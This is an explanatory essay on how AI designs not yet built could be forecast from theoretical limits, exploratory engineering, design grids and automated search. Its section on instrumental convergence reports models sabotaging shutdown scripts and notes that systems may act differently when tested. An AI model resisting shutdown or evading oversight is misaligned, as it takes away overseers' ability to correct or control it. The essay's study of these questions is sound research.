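Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. So no AI system that runs on an ordinary computer, whatever its design, can reliably tell for every program whether it would ever do a particular kind of harm. This assumes that the system can compute only what a Turing machine can. Most scientists accept that assumption for all physical systems, though the physicist Roger Penrose has disputed it.

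Rice's theorem still allows people to check particular programs, especially ones written to be easy to check. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow notes that programmers usually knew how a well-designed program worked. With neural networks, they can mostly only observe the inputs and outputs. The theorem applies equally to both kinds of program, so whether people will be able to understand a future AI system depends on its design.

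David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem of 1996 shows that no learning method does better than another on cases it has not seen, when results are averaged with equal weight over all possible rules for labeling the cases. Suppose an unknown rule labels each of three objects 0 or 1, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. Two rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the third object. If all eight rules are equally likely, every learner will be right half the time, whether it uses an advanced neural network or flips a coin. Wolpert and William Macready published a similar result for search methods in 1997.

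The no-free-lunch theorem would rule out a general-purpose learner only if the world were equally likely to obey any possible rule. In that case there would almost certainly be no pattern to learn, because nearly all the possible rules for labelling, say, a million objects have none. A learner that favours simple patterns will do well in a world that has them. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data tend to have simple patterns and that neural networks tend to favour them, which would explain why one kind of network succeeds at so many tasks. The theorem implies that every successful future design will need some assumptions that suit the world, but a forecaster can't deduce from it what those assumptions will be, or whether transformers already have good enough ones.

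### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists rely on many limits that nobody has proved. One of the most important is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with up to three parts. For example, making *a* and *c* true satisfies both "*a* or *b* or not *c*" and "not *a* or *c* or *d*". With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try.

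Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Researchers had lowered *c* to about 0.39, but under the hypothesis they could not keep lowering it towards zero. A stronger version, SETH, concerns conditions with *k* parts and says that as *k* grows, the best possible algorithm gets closer to trying all 2ⁿ choices.

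OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26, 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, has a running time of about 2 to the power of

*n* × (log log *n* / √log *n*),

apart from a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* is small enough to save the hypothesis. The algorithm works for every fixed *k*, and SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. An Anthropic model had found its own algorithm on October 16. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it wrote 14 million tokens in the process and had no human input.

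The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to one, it equals 1 for 2¹⁶ variables, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷). The actual algorithm has even less practical effect. Szeider calculated from the paper's settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of it will ever beat the methods already used in practice for such problems.

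The refutation matters more for what researchers had inferred from the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds or thousands of published limits depended on it. Some of those limits are now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the result gives faster-than-exponential algorithms for several other problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network none of whom know each other. Other limits have lost their support but may still be true. For example, ETH implied that nobody could find a group of *k* mutual friends much faster than by checking every group of that size.

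The refutation does not affect some limits. The best algorithms for the Traveling Salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Brunner and colleagues recommend replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any *c* below 1, such as 0.99. For a million variables, a *c* of 0.99 would reduce the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 871,000, so most of the old limits still hold in a slightly weaker form. But the replacement is also a conjecture, and Brunner and colleagues have already discussed what to assume if it fails.

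| Limit | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat | Second law of thermodynamics | Stands |
| No program can decide whether every program stops | Proof | Stands |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps | Conjecture (ETH) | False |
| Finding three numbers in a list of *n* that sum to zero takes about *n*² steps | Conjecture | False |
| Attention over *n* tokens takes about *n*² steps | Conjecture (formerly SETH, now orthogonal vectors) | Open |
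| Traveling Salesman has no efficient algorithm | Conjecture (P ≠ NP) | Open |

With full attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid this, even by approximating the result, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) extends the argument to rival designs. If SETH holds, no network whose computation grows more slowly than the square of its input length can solve certain tasks, such as finding the two most similar documents in a large collection. A forecaster in 2025 could have cited these results as a mathematical reason to expect any successor to the transformer to keep something like full attention.

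SETH is false, so that reason no longer works as stated, though it may be possible to repair it. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that some of the main proofs about attention go through an intermediate problem. The problem is to determine, given two lists of *n* strings of zeros and ones, whether there is a pair, one from each list, that never has a one in the same position. The "orthogonal vectors" conjecture is that this takes about *n*² steps, and if it is true, these limits on attention still hold. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that the conjecture is still open and proves a version of it for a restricted kind of circuit. But SETH had been one of the main reasons to believe the conjecture, so a forecaster should now be less sure of the limit on attention, even though the proofs remain valid.

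Experience so far agrees with the theory. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) reports that faster substitutes for attention lose accuracy as models grow, and even Kimi K3 keeps full attention in some of its layers. This evidence covers only the substitutes people have tried, so it doesn't show that every future design will need full attention.

Expert opinion about unproved limits has a mixed record. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of several strong assumptions, including SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, AI had refuted SETH and, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports, proved the Unique Games Conjecture. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams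 refuted another conjecture in the table, about three numbers that sum to zero, by finding an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps.

Proved limits on ordinary computation are surprisingly weak. Chukhin notes that nobody has proved that any problem with quickly checkable solutions requires a circuit whose size grows faster than in proportion to the input. Fortnow still believes that P does not equal NP, but in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he says he does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". A commenter replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people have solved problems that once looked just as hopeless.

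Even if P does not equal NP, that may not limit AI much. The limits concern the hardest cases of a problem, and Fortnow points out that neural networks could still work well on the cases people care about. Delivery companies plan good routes every day without a fast algorithm for every possible map. To use a computational limit in a forecast, someone would have to prove it, show that it applies to the cases that matter, and show that a good approximation would not be enough. Nobody has done all of this for most abilities people want to forecast.

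### The ideal agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that does not depend on how an agent works. They wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

π is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Each μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, such as a game of chess or a maze. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Σ means adding up the results for all such environments, and Υ is the agent's score.

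The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, while one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the first adds 512 times as much to its score as one that earns the full reward in the second. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that all agents score equally on this measure.

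AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes's rule as observations arrive. It chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward under these weights. It explores when the information gained would increase that reward, so it needs no separate rule for exploration.

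The system's prediction method, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, comes with a guarantee that limits its total error. Suppose that a random process of complexity *K* produces an endless sequence of zeros and ones. At each step, take the difference between Solomonoff's probability for the next digit and the true probability, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence is at most about 0.35 × *K*. For a process that a 1,000-bit program can describe, the sum is at most about 350, so the predicted probabilities eventually come very close to the true ones.

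Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, think such theory can significantly reduce uncertainty about paradigm shifts. Forecasters usually extrapolate from current systems, which could mislead them if later systems are very different. The theory of AIXI instead describes an upper bound for every design, including how much any agent can learn on average from a given amount of data. It also gives Genewein and colleagues some reason to think the current design could support much more progress. They see pretraining as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, and adding planning to a good enough predictor would give something like AIXI. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

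The bound is so high that it excludes very little. Because no computer can run AIXI or calculate *K* for every environment, Hutter devised a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for a limited time. The computation needed for each action still grows in proportion to 2^*l*. Allowing programs of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, would multiply it by about 10³⁰¹. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that needs far less computation and learned simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a small version of Pac-Man. This approximation did not lead to today's systems, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

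AIXI is also uncomputable, unlike any real machine. Because it considers only computable environments, it can't represent the world as containing itself. A real system runs on hardware that people can damage, copy or switch off, which matters a great deal for how it should act. A more recent extension of the theory lets agents reason about environments that contain them, but it too is mathematics and not a plan for a machine.

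The word "simple" is also a problem, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the theory does not specify one. The choice of language changes the error bound for prediction only by a constant, but Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that it can greatly affect an agent that acts. With an unlucky choice, AIXI may predict that any departure from a fixed routine will bring permanent disaster, and so never try one. They concluded that the intelligence score is subjective. Genewein and colleagues say the issue may be more than a "theoretical nuisance" in practice, which seems too mild if changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

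The theory of the ideal agent is still useful for working out what a new design could improve. It treats learning from data, planning, and exploring as separate abilities, so a forecaster can ask which of them a proposed design does better. But the theory can't be used to predict when a new AI design will arrive or how it will work, just as nobody in 1850 could have used a thermodynamic limit on engines to predict whether petrol or steam would power the cars of 1950.

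### Exploratory engineering

Physical law can also show that something *is* possible. Eric Drexler, who later proposed viewing AI as a collection of services, developed a method for this while studying molecular machines and called it *exploratory engineering*. An exploratory engineer only has to show that a device would work if someone built it, even if nobody yet has the tools, whereas an ordinary engineer has to design a product that a factory can make at a reasonable price. The exploratory engineer can therefore choose whatever is easiest to analyse, assume unfavourable values wherever the numbers are uncertain, and leave a generous safety margin.

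Spaceflight is a good historical example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where Δ*v* is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses with and without fuel. Reaching orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, as he suggested, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The fuelled rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible, especially for a rocket that drops its empty tanks. The equation could not tell him when anyone would do it. The rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene instead of hydrogen.

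Drexler applied the method to computing in *Nanosystems* (1992). He estimated that a computer made of sliding molecular rods could carry out about 10¹⁶ instructions a second for each watt of power. He chose rods because he could calculate their behaviour more reliably than that of electrons at the same scale, and he did not claim that they would make the best computer. If the analysis is right, this figure is a lower bound on what future hardware could achieve, since a cleverer design might do much better. The calculation doesn't predict when anyone will build such a machine, so the fact that nobody has built one since 1992 doesn't refute it.

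The human brain provides the simplest lower bound on what is physically possible for AI. It runs on about 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so it is physically possible for a data centre of that size to do at least as much thinking as 50 million people, though nobody knows how to build the hardware.

Genewein and colleagues make a related argument about software. If a human-level AI system is a program on a digital computer, then whatever its design, people can copy it with everything it has learned, pause it, restore it from a backup, and run it faster on better chips. The researchers think that millions or billions of copies, each working orders of magnitude faster, would be hard to describe as anything less than superintelligence, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. Some problems would still be hard to solve with extra copies,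 because experiments take time and large groups are hard to coordinate.

Whether an AI system can be copied easily depends on its design. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has described "mortal computation", in which a network learns to use the physical quirks of one particular analog chip. What it learned would be useless on another chip and would be lost with the hardware unless the network had been used to train a successor. Genewein and colleagues include analog computing among the paradigm shifts they consider. Forecasters should therefore expect digital systems to be easy to copy, but not assume this of every system.

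Critics of exploratory engineering have mostly attacked Drexler's molecular machines. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine could not place atoms one by one, because its "fingers" would be too thick and would stick to the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that the ribosomes in living cells already assemble molecules precisely. In 2006 a review by the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what speeds, error rates or efficiencies manufacturing with such machines would eventually reach. This criticism is serious because even a tenfold safety margin may be worthless if the engineer's calculation omits an important effect.

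An additional difficulty with AI is that no theory connects the description of a learning system with the abilities it will have, whereas Tsiolkovsky had a theory that let him calculate a rocket's speed from its exhaust. This is why people had to train GPT-3 to find out what it could do. Exploratory engineering can therefore give lower bounds on energy, speed and numbers of copies only by assuming the system's intelligence.

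### Goals that most agents would share

Some researchers think they can predict how advanced AI systems will tend to behave, whatever their design or goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its makers took special care, because it couldn't win games while off. It would also want more computing power to play better. Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), listing several aims that would serve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. People now call this idea *instrumental convergence*.

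*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves that in a wide class of environments, agents with most reward functions do better by keeping their options open. For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is assigned a reward at random, in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 3/4 probability that staying on gives the agent the highest reward. With a million outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the probability is almost 1.

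The result depends on what counts as an outcome. If we treat the three outcomes as one, "still running", and give it a single random reward, the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The Good–Turing estimate of new types of AI design had the same weakness. The theorem also covers only agents that choose the best possible action, while training produces networks that only do roughly what earned a reward before. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that do not choose optimally, if changing their goal can redirect their behaviour in the right way.

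In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the argument by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires and using decision theory to work out what it would prefer. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and choose actions that allow more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including survival and gathering resources, and concluded that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

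Christian Tarsney (2025) is somewhat more sympathetic. He thinks that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. Money and a good reputation, for example, are useful for different things. He also argues that the prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly complete power, because complete power would help with almost any goal. If he is right, the argument is least informative about weak systems, which people can already test, and most informative about very powerful ones, which they can't yet test.

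Developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2024) have proposed building systems whose final goal is to be shut down, which would remove the usual reason to resist shutdown. Such a system might still misbehave to make people shut it down. But the proposal shows that a claim about most possible goals may not hold for the goals that training produces.

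All these arguments assume that the system has goals, meaning that it chooses actions for their effects on the world over some period of time. Omohundro defended this assumption by arguing that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can lead it in a circle, charging a small fee for each swap. An intelligent system would notice the loss and make its preferences consistent, and a consistent agent acts as if it were maximising some quantity. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that acting this way doesn't imply having goals in the sense these arguments need. A robot that only twitches maximises the amount of twitching, but it has no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown unless that quantity includes future twitching.

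So consistency alone doesn't make a system goal-directed in the relevant sense, and Drexler's bounded services would be capable without being goal-directed. A better reason to expect goal-directed systems is that companies want AI that can finish long projects without supervision, and they train for it. This reason could also apply to future designs, since customers will probably still want long projects finished. But it is an empirical claim about what people will build, not a consequence of intelligence.

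Experiments with current models give mixed evidence. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down mid-task, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Omohundro would have predicted this. But when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated similar behaviour in a Gemini model, it seemed to result from ambiguity about which instruction had priority, and the model complied once they made this clear. Resistance to shutdown can therefore have causes other than a drive to survive, and those causes may well be specific to models trained to follow instructions and complete tasks.

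Predictions about a design that nobody has thought of should be conditional. If the system pursues long-term outcomes, shutdown would prevent them, and it is able to resist shutdown, then it will have a reason to resist unless its goals or training give it a stronger reason not to. These conditions don't specify a mechanism, such as a transformer, and people could investigate the first and third by testing a new system's behaviour before they understood how it worked. However, a capable system might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

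## How can unbuilt designs be listed or searched for?

If the next leading AI design is a new combination of known parts, someone could list it before anyone builds it. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky devised a systematic way to list such combinations in the 1940s. Since then, other researchers have drawn maps of possible minds, used statistics to forecast which ideas scientists will combine, and written programs that search for new designs.

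### Zwicky's jet engines

Zwicky's method, *morphological analysis*, divides a problem into dimensions, lists the options for each, and forms every combination of one option per dimension. For jet engines, University of Udine's *Morphological Analysis* names three of his dimensions: the mechanism that produces thrust, the fuel, and the oxidizer (the substance the fuel reacts with). One combination is a ramjet that takes oxygen from the air and burns solid fuel. Some combinations matched existing engines, and for each of the others Zwicky asked "Why not?" He wanted a "schematic perspective over all of the possible solutions" (Zwicky 1948, in *Fritz Zwicky*), so that engineers could choose among them instead of working on whichever one they happened to think of.

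*Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reproduces the grid from Fritz Zwicky's 1962 book on propulsion. The grid has six dimensions with 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 options, giving 576 combinations.

Zwicky (1961) recalled in *The March Into Inner and Outer Space* that an earlier analysis, covering jet engines that run on chemical fuels, led him in 1943 to invent several "hydrojet" engines for use under water. The fuel in a hydrojet reacts with the surrounding water instead of air, releasing heat and hydrogen gas at very high pressure. Time's *Science* reported in March 1949 that he had developed such an engine for the US Navy, presumably for torpedoes or anti-submarine weapons.

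The only evidence that the grid led to the hydrojet is Zwicky's own account, and he spent decades promoting the method. In 1943 he also proposed "terrajet" engines for vehicles that would carry people through solid earth, but nobody has built one. Listing both engines would not have shown which was worth building.

### Checking combinations in pairs

Zwicky's method requires someone to examine the combinations one by one, which soon becomes impractical. Tom Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) gives the example of seven dimensions with six options each, which make 279,936 combinations. Checking pairs of options is much quicker, since if two options conflict, every combination containing both can be discarded. Ritchey, who has done much to revive Zwicky's method, named this check "cross-consistency assessment". He explains in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (1998)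 that Russell Rhyne and Ute von Reibnitz had developed it independently in the 1980s.

The number of combinations is the product of the number of options on each dimension. Multiplying the numbers of options for every two dimensions and adding the results gives the number of pairs of options. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, works through a grid with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 options, which has 768 combinations but only 144 pairs. A sixth dimension with four options would quadruple the combinations to 3,072 but add only 76 pairs.

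Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair. The first is logical. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, a policy of giving everyone shelters of the same quality contradicted building only in the largest cities. The second is empirical. A plan for reducing disasters cannot combine "earthquake" with "prevent it from happening", at least not yet. In aircraft propulsion, the National Academies' *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003) similarly rules out some engine types immediately as physically impossible. The third is normative, meaning people consider the combination undesirable. Ritchey advises using this reason with care and labelling it clearly.

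He reports that the check often removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. In one part of the shelter study, it left 45 of 2,304.

### A grid for AI designs

The same method works for AI designs. The grid below has five dimensions.

| Dimension | Current design | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Digital processors | Spiking chips; analog chips |
| Learning signal | Human-made data, then reward | Reward from the start; predicting the system's own sensor readings; selection among varied copies |
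| When learning happens | Before release | In scheduled periods after release; continuously |
| Medium of internal work | Written text | Internal numerical states; formal symbols |
| Organisation | One model, or copies under one controller | A market of specialists; a population that exchanges weights learned in use |

There are 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations and 102 pairs of options from different dimensions. The three kinds of hardware form 39 pairs with the 13 options in the other four dimensions. The learning signals add 36 pairs, the times of learning add 18, and the last two dimensions add 9.

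The current design takes the first option on every dimension, although some of these options describe it only roughly. For example, a transformer does a lot of arithmetic between one word and the next, so "written text" describes only how it carries out long chains of reasoning. A model that did its multi-step reasoning in its internal numerical states instead would be using *latent reasoning*, the second option for the medium.

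A few of the 102 pairs clearly conflict. If the members of a population learn only before release, they have no weights learned in use to exchange. This logical contradiction removes 36 combinations. Analog chips also conflict with exchanging weights if, as in Geoffrey Hinton's "mortal computation", what a network learns depends on the quirks of one chip. That rules out 36 combinations, 12 of which had already been removed, leaving 264.

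A third conflict, between analog chips and symbolic work, is more arguable. The two seem a poor match because analog values drift and formal symbols must not change. Removing this pair leaves 240 combinations. But an engineer could keep the symbols in ordinary digital memory next to the analog chip. The grid has no option for mixed hardware, so the apparent conflict may come from how it lists the options.

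Rejecting these three pairs removes only 26% of the grid. Specialists who checked all 102 pairs would find more conflicts, but would probably not reach Ritchey's 90%, because engineers know much less about which AI parts cannot work together than planners know about bomb shelters. Normative objections would remove more of the grid, but a forecaster should ignore them. For example, a safety researcher might reject combining continuous learning with latent reasoning because such a system would be hard to check, but a developer might build it anyway.

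The pairwise check can also rule out workable designs or let unworkable ones through. Ritchey warns against rejecting a pair for a conflict that involves another dimension. For example, someone might rule out analog chips that learn in scheduled periods because developers usually distribute an update by copying weights. But the conflict is between analog chips and copying, which the check has already covered. Rejecting this pair too would remove an analog system that retrains itself every night without copying anything. The check also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more options. If each of three options uses 40% of the available power, any two can work together but all three cannot.

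One of the 240 surviving designs uses spiking chips, learns continuously by predicting its own sensor readings, works in internal numerical states, and belongs to a population that exchanges weights. It might be used in a fleet of repair robots, each of which would predict what its cameras and touch sensors were about to register and adjust its weights whenever it was wrong. From time to time the robots would exchange some of these weights, so that a robot in Oslo could learn from a burst pipe in Lagos. Researchers have tried most of these parts separately on small problems, but nobody has built an advanced AI system that combines them.

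The description is specific enough to raise practical questions. Safety testers could not approve one fixed version, because next month's robots would have different weights, and the testers would have no written reasoning to read. The description does not show how capable the robots would be or whether anyone will want to build them.

### Dimensions that nobody has named

A grid can contain only differences that somebody has thought of. Zwicky described his wartime analysis as covering the "totality" of jet engines powered by chemical propellants, so no combination in it could be a nuclear engine. He knew about that restriction because he had chosen it, but restrictions that nobody has noticed are a bigger problem.

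Suppose we add a sixth dimension to the AI grid for whether a system can change its own architecture, with the options "never", "between versions" and "while running". The grid grows to 972 combinations and 150 pairs, and the fleet of robots, which had looked like one design, becomes three. Without this dimension, readers would probably have assumed that the robots' architecture stayed the same.

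People can find some missing dimensions by looking for what all the combinations have in common, but only if they already have the concepts to describe it. An engineer listing designs for calculating machines in 1930 might have thought of several sources of power and several ways of representing numbers, but probably would not have considered whether the machine keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. The general-purpose machine Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s was to read its instructions from punched cards, and the idea of storing them alongside the data came only in the 1930s and 1940s.

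Ritchey urges users of the method to stay open to combinations that look impossible or "just plain weird", and compares this to Margaret Boden's work on combinational creativity. The comparison is apt, because the method can help people find new combinations of known parts but not an idea that requires a new concept.

### Maps of possible minds

Some researchers have tried to describe the whole range of possible minds without starting from the parts engineers already have. The philosopher Aaron Sloman made an influential attempt in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). He argued that people, other animals and machines differ in many separate abilities, so we shouldn't draw a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. He also denied that these differences form a smooth scale, because some changes in design make a sudden difference to what a system can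 do.

If Sloman is right, one design may have an important ability that another lacks completely, even when the two differ on only one dimension of a grid, so a forecaster cannot assume that a design close to today's will behave much like today's. A list of combinations does not show these differences in ability.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took a more general approach in 2014. He reasoned that if every mind is a program, then each one is a finite string of zeros and ones, which is also a whole number. Someone could therefore list all possible minds by counting upwards. The list would include every unconceived design that can run on a computer but, like Alan Bundy's space of all programs, it would not help anyone find one. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can reliably pick out the programs that behave intelligently.

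In his 2016 essay *Conscious Exotica*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan mapped beings on two axes, their similarity to humans and their capacity for consciousness. An adult human scores high on both and a brick scores low on both. He was especially interested in beings that might be conscious but very unlike us, and he thought we could have great difficulty recognising them.

Shanahan's axes describe what a being is like, not how it works. Systems from many different parts of the AI grid could therefore share a point on his map, and two systems with the same design could be at different points after different training. A map like his can help forecasters consider kinds of AI they had ignored, but it does not help engineers build them.

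The empty regions of a map are also hard to interpret. In 1966 the palaeontologist David Raup described the shapes of coiled shells with a few numbers and found that real species occupy only a small part of the space of possible shells. Some of the missing shells may be impossible to grow, others may be useless to an animal, and evolution may never have produced the rest. Similarly, an unbuilt AI design may be impractical or an overlooked opportunity.

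### Forecasting which ideas people will combine

Mario Krenn and colleagues attempted to predict which combination researchers will try next, which grids and maps do not show. Their project, Science4Cast, used published papers, and its results came out in 2023. They collected about 143,000 AI papers posted online between 1992 and 2020 and extracted about 64,000 concepts from the titles and abstracts. They then built a network that links two concepts if at least one paper mentions both.

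The researchers organised a competition in which entrants received the network as it stood in 2017 and had to rank unlinked pairs of concepts by how likely they were to be linked by 2020. A method's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing would score 50%, and the best entries scored more than 90%.

The most successful methods used hand-chosen features, such as how many neighbours two concepts shared. The researchers were surprised that these methods did better than neural networks that learned directly from the data. Much of the near future of AI research can apparently be predicted from simple facts about which topics are popular and close together.

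A method that scores 90% can still be wrong about most of the links it suggests, because new links are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million unlinked pairs will become linked. A method that picks out 90% of these and wrongly picks out 10% of the rest would list 900 correct pairs and 99,900 incorrect ones, so fewer than 1% of its suggestions would be right. The top of the ranking should be more accurate than the list as a whole, but 64,000 concepts form about two billion pairs, so even a very good ranking leaves many to sort through.

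The forecast also covers only what people will study, not what will work. A predicted pair of concepts counts as correct if one paper mentions both, even if the paper reports a failure. In a later project, Xuemei Gu and Krenn tried to predict which new pairs would attract many citations. This is closer to predicting importance, but fashionable ideas attract citations too.

Finally, the method can link only concepts that are already in the network. "Chain-of-thought prompting", the practice of having a model write out its intermediate steps, got its name in 2022. A network that ended in 2020 might have suggested studying "language model" together with "reasoning", which would have been a useful hint, but it would not have included the technique itself.

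Language models can go further than links and predict an experiment's result from its description. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this for AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They gave a model two competing ideas and asked which would do better on a set of standard tests. Their system combined a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a program that looked up relevant papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new comparisons. On a set of questions about language research, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, about the same as guessing.

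Models without the special training, including o3, also did no better than chance, so the skill seems to have come from studying many past results. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better. The trained system was right about 64% of the time on unpublished ideas, including some that an AI system had proposed, so it is less likely that it had just remembered the answers.

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues found something similar in neuroscience. They showed language models and human experts two versions of an abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered ones. The models identified the real version about 81% of the time and the experts about 63%.

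These systems help with choosing among many possible designs, which a grid does not. A good predictor might have ranked GPT-3 highly in 2010 if given a description of its main elements and several rival designs, but nobody knows, because the results it would have needed for training did not yet exist. A predictor trained on small improvements to transformers may be unreliable for a system that works on different principles.

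### Programs that search for designs

Programs can also generate and test designs. An automated search needs a set of designs it can produce, a way of choosing what to try next, and a score for each attempt. Google researchers used this kind of search to arrange the layers of neural networks in 2016, and in 2020 they used a system called AutoML-Zero to search for whole learning methods.

More ambitious systems followed in 2025. Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs, and DiscoRL, which searches for reinforcement learning rules. Researchers in Shanghai published ASI-ARCH, which designs network architectures. A team from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code.

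| System | What it can change | How it scores an attempt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search (2016) | Sizes of, and connections between, the layers of a network | Accuracy on images it was not trained on | 3.65% error on a standard test, slightly better than similar hand-made networks |
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Short programs made of basic mathematical operations | Accuracy on small image tasks | Rediscovered small neural networks and the usual way of training them |
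| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Any code the user marks | Any automatic test the user writes | Multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 steps instead of 49 |
| ASI-ARCH (2025) | Code for cheaper forms of attention | Training results and a language model's opinion | 106 designs that beat existing ones at small scale |
| DiscoRL (2025) | A network that tells agents what to learn | The rewards the agents earn | Beat hand-made rules on a set of 57 Atari games |
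| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's own program, but not its model's weights | Share of programming tasks solved | Rose from 20% to 50% on a standard test |

Neural architecture search stayed within limits people had set. It could choose the size of a layer but could not replace layers with something else. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking networks at random from such spaces worked about as well as leading search methods. Much of the credit therefore belonged to the people who had chosen a space full of good networks.

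AutoML-Zero had far more freedom because it started from empty programs, but it still arrived at methods researchers already knew, such as neural networks. Its designers had supplied operations on lists and tables of numbers, which suit neural networks, and had divided every program into separate parts for setting up, predicting and learning. These choices may explain the result, or neural networks may be a natural solution that any thorough search will find.

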